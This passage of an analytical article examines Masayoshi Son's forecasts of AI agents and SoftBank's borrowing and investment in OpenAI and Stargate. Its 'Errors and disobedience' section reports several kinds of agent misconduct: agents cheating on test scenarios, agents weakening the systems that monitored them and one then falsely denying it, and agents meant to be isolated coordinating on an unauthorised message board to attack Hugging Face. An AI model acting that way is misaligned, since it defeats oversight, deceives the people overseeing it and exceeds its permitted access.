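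Goto did give an update there on Cristal intelligence, the service through which the group had meant to deploy the agents. In February 2026 SoftBank and OpenAI were still preparing its full launch, and it was to run on Frontier, OpenAI's platform that helps companies introduce agents. So at least part of the coordinating software that Son's team had needed to build was coming from OpenAI.

Looking ahead to 2026, Miyakawa still cited "more than 2.5 million" agents, according to Coverager's *SoftBank CEO says society that coexists with AI is near*. His company's plan to 2030, in SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings* (2026), has no target for the number of agents. It aims to double revenue from cloud services and AI, which is a more useful goal because revenue counts only what customers pay for. Agents had not replaced the staff by March 2026, three months after the deadline, when SoftBank Corp.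 and its subsidiaries had 58,432 employees, according to SoftBank's corporate website.

### Errors and disobedience

Son dismissed hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make with confidence, as a "temporary and minor problem". He was partly right that they were temporary. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model had previously got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

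The remaining errors matter more when a task has more steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Son's design makes this worse, since most of his agents take their work from other agents and may pass on mistakes they receive. Agents can also check each other, which works well when checking is easy, as when a program either runs or crashes. It works less well in a negotiation, where a bad deal may look much like a good one.

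Hallucination is also no longer the main worry. Agents sometimes understand a task and cheat on it anyway. The security company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 test scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Testers choose scenarios that tempt a model to cheat, so these rates don't describe ordinary office work. Astra's result, the best in the test, is good news for a company that buys from OpenAI. But at ¥40 a month SoftBank would be looking for cheap models, and Flash is Google's line of faster and cheaper ones.

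OpenAI's disclosures are more worrying for Son's plan, because he has tied it closely to that company. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In two further cases, reported in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied it. At the 2025 event Altman had praised agents for being able to carry out a "vaguely defined complex task", but vaguer instructions leave an agent to decide more for itself about what it may do.

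Communication between agents, which Son said he was excited to see, adds another risk. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). A billion agents would have far more opportunities to coordinate without authorisation.

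Son also presented self-copying and self-improvement as advantages, while OpenAI's safety framework treats both as potential dangers. These views can be compatible, because starting another copy of a program on a company's own servers is routine and an administrator can shut it down. The danger comes when agents copy or change themselves without permission. The operating system would have had to prevent that, but Son did not have it yet.

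### A hundred trillion by 2040

At SoftBank World in July 2026, Son forecast 100 trillion agents by 2040, 100,000 times the billion in his earlier plan. He expected them all to decide and act for themselves and to deal with one another without a human in between. The Next Web noted that he offered no model to support the forecast. He gives the same number for the synapses in a human brain, which may be a coincidence.

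The forecast of 100 trillion agents comes to about 11,000 for every person alive in 2040. In the same speech, Son said AI would need three terawatts of power by then and cost $5 trillion a year. Divided equally, that is 0.03 watts and five cents a year per agent. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and Son's 2025 price of ¥40 a month comes to more than three dollars a year. Most of these agents would therefore have to be very simple or switched off nearly all the time.

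Son said the world would become "agent-centric" and that "for better or for worse, it will happen and it can't be stopped". Yet at an event in Kyoto in October 2026, he warned that superintelligence could be "super dangerous" if the wrong people had it, and said governments would need to trust each other to keep it under control. *Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic and put it in the context of recent security breaches by AI models.

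Son had also warned in his June 2025 letter that AI more capable than people "could pose significant risks" if it lacked empathy. He then set the worry aside, saying he did not believe AI was "that foolish", since humanity had created and nurtured it. But an AI can lack empathy without being foolish. A very capable system can know what people value without caring about it, and can pursue a goal that harms people without making any error of reasoning. Son's point about nurturing is stronger, because developers can train models to behave well and have had some success, though the cases that OpenAI disclosed happened despite such training.

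The Kyoto warning concerns people who would misuse AI, and agreements between countries could help with that. Such agreements would do much less about agents that nobody is directing, and Son expects to have 100 trillion of those by 2040.

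## The money committed to OpenAI and Stargate

By October 2026 SoftBank Group had paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI. It began with $500 million in a funding round that closed in October 2024, the same week as Son's keynote. In the keynote, Son praised OpenAI's new model, o1, but did not mention that SoftBank was buying shares in the company.

In January 2025 Son appeared at the White House with President Trump, Altman and Larry Ellison of Oracle to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres within four years. SoftBank was to handle the financing and OpenAI the operations. Two weeks later Son and Altman launched Cristal intelligence in Tokyo. SoftBank agreed to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's technology for its own companies, and the partners planned an equally owned joint venture to sell the service to other Japanese firms. The annual fee equalled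 about 80% of OpenAI's 2024 revenue, which was about $3.7 billion.

| Date | Deal | Announced sum | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI funding round | $0.5 billion | Paid |
| January 2025 | Stargate | $500 billion from all sources | One site operating, others under construction |
| February 2025 | Cristal intelligence | $3 billion a year | Continuing commitment |
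| March 2025 | OpenAI funding round | Up to $40 billion | SoftBank paid $30 billion in 2025 and left the rest to co-investors |
| February 2026 | OpenAI funding round | $30 billion | Paid in three instalments, the last on 1 October |

SoftBank invested most of the 2025 money after that July's keynote. Its total investment in OpenAI was $10.8 billion by the end of September and $34.6 billion by the end of December, according to the finance magazine IFR. The December total consists of $30 billion from the 2025 round, the original $500 million and $4.1 billion of other purchases, including shares bought from OpenAI's employees. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives the terms of the next $30 billion and the expected total of $64.6 billion.

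Press totals for 2026 differ mainly because some include promised money and others only money already paid. Ono's July total of $34.6 billion was already out of date, since SoftBank had paid two more instalments of $10 billion each. Stargate's $500 billion is a target for combined spending by all investors and lenders. The Information reported in January 2025 that SoftBank and OpenAI would each contribute $19 billion of their own money.

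### Selling and borrowing

SoftBank Group's businesses do not earn enough to cover investments this large, so it sells holdings and borrows. In October 2025 it sold its whole Nvidia stake for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). It also sold $9.17 billion of shares in the American carrier T-Mobile, Parameter reported, and in the last quarter of the year it borrowed another $9.1 billion against shares in Arm and SoftBank Corp.

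In SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, Goto, the finance chief, explains that the group first takes a bridge loan, a short-term bank loan that lets it invest at once, and then replaces it with longer-term finance. In March 2026 it arranged a bridge loan of up to $40 billion, mainly for OpenAI. It drew $30 billion and had repaid all of it by 15 September.

New borrowing funded most of that repayment. 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the group's filings, lists a new bank loan of $11.87 billion, a further $5 billion borrowed against Arm shares and $7.35 billion raised using all the group's Intel shares.

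In August SoftBank borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. It had bought some of those shares with loans from many of the same lenders, according to Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026). A month earlier, 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* had relayed a report that the planned loan had been cut to $6 billion because lenders found an unlisted company hard to value.

SoftBank Group measures its financial safety by net debt as a share of the value of its holdings. It promises to keep this ratio below 25% in normal times and 35% in an emergency. At the end of September 2026 the ratio was 15.9%, and the group's holdings minus its net debt came to ¥59.8 trillion. These figures imply net debt of about ¥11.3 trillion ($71 billion) and holdings of about ¥71 trillion. According to a note in its annual report, the group deducts loans secured on particular shares from the value of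 those shares instead of counting them as debt, so the ratio understates how indebted the group is.

By this measure SoftBank could survive the loss of its whole OpenAI stake, which would raise the ratio to about 23%, allowing for the October instalment. But a fall of only about 7% in its other holdings would then push the ratio past 25%, and a fall of about a third would push it past 35%. Those holdings would probably lose value if OpenAI collapsed, since Arm's share price also depends on enthusiasm for AI. The group's net assets fell 17% between June and September without any such collapse.

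The rating agency S&P rates SoftBank Group BB+, one step below investment grade. It raised the outlook from negative to stable in July 2026, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* reported that S&P raised the outlook because Arm's share price had risen, and that S&P's Makiko Yoshimura called OpenAI's credit "very weak".

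Investors have since become more nervous. BriefTea's *SoftBank credit risk hits highest since 2009 on OpenAI worries*, a summary of a December Bloomberg report, puts the annual cost of insuring SoftBank's debt at about 5.85% of the amount insured. If lenders expected to recover 40% after a default, that price would imply a roughly 10% chance of default each year. The actual estimate is lower because insurers also charge for bearing the risk.

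SoftBank's large gains on OpenAI are unrealized. It had paid $54.6 billion for shares that it valued at $99.6 billion at the end of September. Nearly all of the $45 billion gain comes from shares bought by the end of 2025, which had more than doubled in value. The valuation, unchanged since March, comes from funding rounds in which SoftBank was one of the biggest buyers. With no new gain on OpenAI, the group lost ¥768 billion ($4.9 billion) between April and September, after a profit of ¥2.9 trillion a year earlier. Its finance costs more than doubled, to ¥791 billion.

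### What Stargate has built

Stargate began as a joint venture, but in February 2026 the venture had no staff and was developing no data centres, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. The partners had disagreed about who was responsible for what and were making separate two-party deals. The name now mostly refers to data centres that serve OpenAI.

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks construction from satellite images and company statements, lists one Stargate site as operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the Texas site had 824 megawatts of computing equipment by November 2026, at a cost of $31.2 billion. That makes it the third-largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Oracle had confirmed the delivery of six of the eight buildings by September, and Epoch AI inferred the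 last two from the pace of earlier ones. Such inferences can be premature. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operating, but Epoch AI later reduced the count to two.

Abilene's cost is about 6% of the promised $500 billion, and nearly half of the four years have passed. The partners have spent more than that in total, since six other American sites were under construction in April, but most of those are not due until the end of 2028. SoftBank has little to do with Abilene. Crusoe, an American developer, built the site, and Oracle owns the chips.

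Crusoe finished the first two buildings there in a year, but later ones fell months behind, and equipment faults took the site offline for days during its first winter, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe built its own gas-fired power plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including power plants but not chips, compared with the usual $9 billion to $11 billion for the building alone. Amazon used grid power for a data centre in Indiana serving OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and passed a gigawatt there in March 2026.

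SoftBank's main Stargate site is in Milam County, Texas, and its subsidiary SB Energy is building it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) reports that no computing equipment was running there in July 2026, projects a cost of $32.5 billion, and names SoftBank as owner of the chips. Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate* instead describes 15-year leases, signed in January 2026, under which OpenAI rents the buildings and supplies its own chips. Chips are most of the cost of an AI data centre, so if Baxtel is right, SoftBank has much less money at stake in Milam and will earn rent from OpenAI.

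In August 2026 OpenAI leased a far larger SB Energy campus in Ohio for 20 years. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and that construction will continue until 2032. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover a shortfall of up to $105 billion.

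Goto plans to pay for such projects mostly with loans that lenders can recover only from the project. If a data centre fails, SoftBank should lose no more than the money it put in, but that can be a large sum. Another SoftBank subsidiary made advance payments for generating equipment for American data centres, then changed its plans, and the group lost $3.73 billion. SoftBank says the loss is unrelated to the Ohio campus. Repaying the loans also depends on OpenAI paying its rent, so trouble at OpenAI would hurt SoftBank as both shareholder and landlord. Oracle is also exposed to OpenAI, which accounts for about half of its $638 billion of contracted business. S&P cut Oracle's rating in July to the lowest investment grade and named OpenAI as a key credit risk.

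### From superintelligence to profit

Son bases his case for these investments on his forecast that superintelligence is about a decade away. He argues that it will need vast amounts of computing, and that the companies that own the models, chips and data centres will take the profit.

Most of today's chips will be obsolete by 2034, when Son expects artificial superintelligence (ASI). Companies commonly write off AI chips over five or six years, so one bought in 2026 has to pay for itself by about 2032. Buildings and power stations last longer, but much of Stargate's cost still has to be recovered from ordinary AI products. Investors could therefore run out of money before ASI arrives, even if Son's forecast is right.

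The need for computing is better supported, because developers have made models more capable by using more of it, both in training and in answering questions. But the amount needed for a given task keeps falling. Altman answered this at SoftBank World in July 2025 by saying that cheaper AI raises demand more than proportionally. If the price falls to a tenth, total spending doubles if people use twenty times as much, but halves if they use only five times as much. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the first outcome in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

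The record so far supports Altman's view. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025 while the price of a given level of ability fell steeply. But models also improved a great deal, so falling prices alone cannot explain the growth. Demand for any product eventually becomes less responsive to price cuts. The cost of insuring SoftBank's debt rose after signs that OpenAI's revenue growth was slowing.

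The claim about who will profit is the weakest. Railways and fibre-optic cables changed the economy but bankrupted many of the companies that built them, because competition passed the benefit to customers. OpenAI faces growing competition from Anthropic and Google (Bloomberg Law, *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI*, 2026). Son has partly protected himself by investing in chips and data centres as well as models. In the six months to September 2026, SoftBank made ¥1.06 trillion on its Intel shares and nothing on OpenAI. Spreading the investments helps if he is wrong about which kind of company will profit, but it would not help if AI became so cheap that none of them did.

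### Five trillion dollars and three terawatts

At SoftBank World in July 2026, Son said his forecast of $5 trillion a year in AI spending by 2040 would be "a rounding error" if AI revenue reached 20% of world GDP, according to The Next Web. World GDP is now about $117 trillion, and 20% of that is $23 trillion. If GDP grew to $210 trillion by 2040, the AI share would be $42 trillion. The spending would be about a fifth of the smaller revenue figure and an eighth of the larger one. Many industries could afford to spend that share of their revenue, but it is too large to be a rounding error.

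The 20% is the bigger assumption. All manufacturing makes up about 16% of world GDP today. Revenue also adds up faster than GDP, because GDP counts only the value each company adds. If a chip maker sells to a data centre, the data centre sells computing to OpenAI, and OpenAI sells a service to a bank, the same dollar can appear in revenue three times.

Son's forecast of three terawatts of power for AI is more than seven times the figure he had given in Riyadh. The Next Web reported that he called this 1.8 times the world's current power consumption. That ratio is wrong. The world generated about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, an average of 3.5 terawatts, so three terawatts would be about 85% of today's supply. A ratio of 1.8 would be about right for the United States and China combined, so the translation may have omitted a qualifier.

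Even the corrected figure of three terawatts would require about 26,000 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times as much as the world added between 2010 and 2024. In 2025 the agency projected that all data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, so their consumption would have to rise 28-fold over the next decade. Son expects gas to supply the power at first and nuclear fusion later, but no commercial fusion plant exists.

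His forecasts of $5 trillion a year in spending and three terawatts of power are also hard to reconcile unless costs fall a long way. Abilene cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of total power, including cooling. At that price, three terawatts would cost $78 trillion, or nearly 16 years of the forecast spending, and the owners would have to replace the earliest chips two or three times before construction finished.

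### The bubble dispute

Son told shareholders in June 2026 that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI", according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). At SoftBank World three weeks later, he compared doubts about AI with doubts about cars and aeroplanes and said AI would transform people's lives "in a way that generates profits".

Cars are a poor example for Son, because hundreds of American car makers went out of business even though cars transformed the world. Investors can pay too much for a technology that works, and that is enough to make a bubble. Son has experienced this himself. SoftBank was Japan's most valuable listed company in February 2000, shortly before its shares fell by roughly 90%, even though the internet went on to do most of what its promoters had promised. SoftBank next held that position in 2026, briefly.

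Critics also worry that much of the money is circulating among the same companies. SoftBank owns part of OpenAI and has agreed to buy its technology. *SB Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that OpenAI rents data centres from SB Energy and has agreed to invest $500 million in it. Nvidia is also investing in SB Energy, is guaranteeing part of OpenAI's lease and will sell the chips for the data centres. Suppliers have long helped customers pay for their products, and the arrangement can work well if people outside the group pay enough for AI, but otherwise every company in it will suffer at once.

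Son can reasonably reply that OpenAI has real customers and uses the capacity it has, whereas much of the new fibre-optic cable lay unused for years in the telecoms crash after 2000. OpenAI's customers and usage are evidence of demand today, but investors are paying prices based on many more years of rapid growth.

### Promotion or conviction

Son gains directly when investors believe him. He owns about a third of SoftBank Group, and he complained to shareholders in June 2026 that the company's market value, about ¥37 trillion, was only half the value of its assets. Optimism about AI also makes it easier for SoftBank to borrow, because a higher Arm share price lowers its debt ratio and improves its credit outlook. Son already had these incentives in 2023, before he owned any of OpenAI, because SoftBank took Arm public three weeks before that year's keynote and kept about 90% of it.

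Son's dealings suggest that he also believes what he says. He sold Nvidia and T-Mobile shares, which he could have turned into cash on any trading day, and bought shares in OpenAI, which is unlisted. If he only wanted to talk up his shares, he would be expected to sell them while excitement was high. SoftBank has instead borrowed against its OpenAI stake because, as Goto explains, selling would mean giving up future gains. Son had also predicted the singularity in public years before SoftBank invested in OpenAI. He left the investment out of his October 2024 keynote, which would be odd if the keynote was meant to promote it.

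Conviction is probably the better explanation, but it is weak evidence that the forecasts are right. Son was also sincere about WeWork, and he was wrong. Nor does a large bet require much confidence, since an investment that could return ten times its cost is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. "Masa is a gambler," a former SoftBank employee told IFR. Shareholders and lenders will bear much of the loss if he is wrong.
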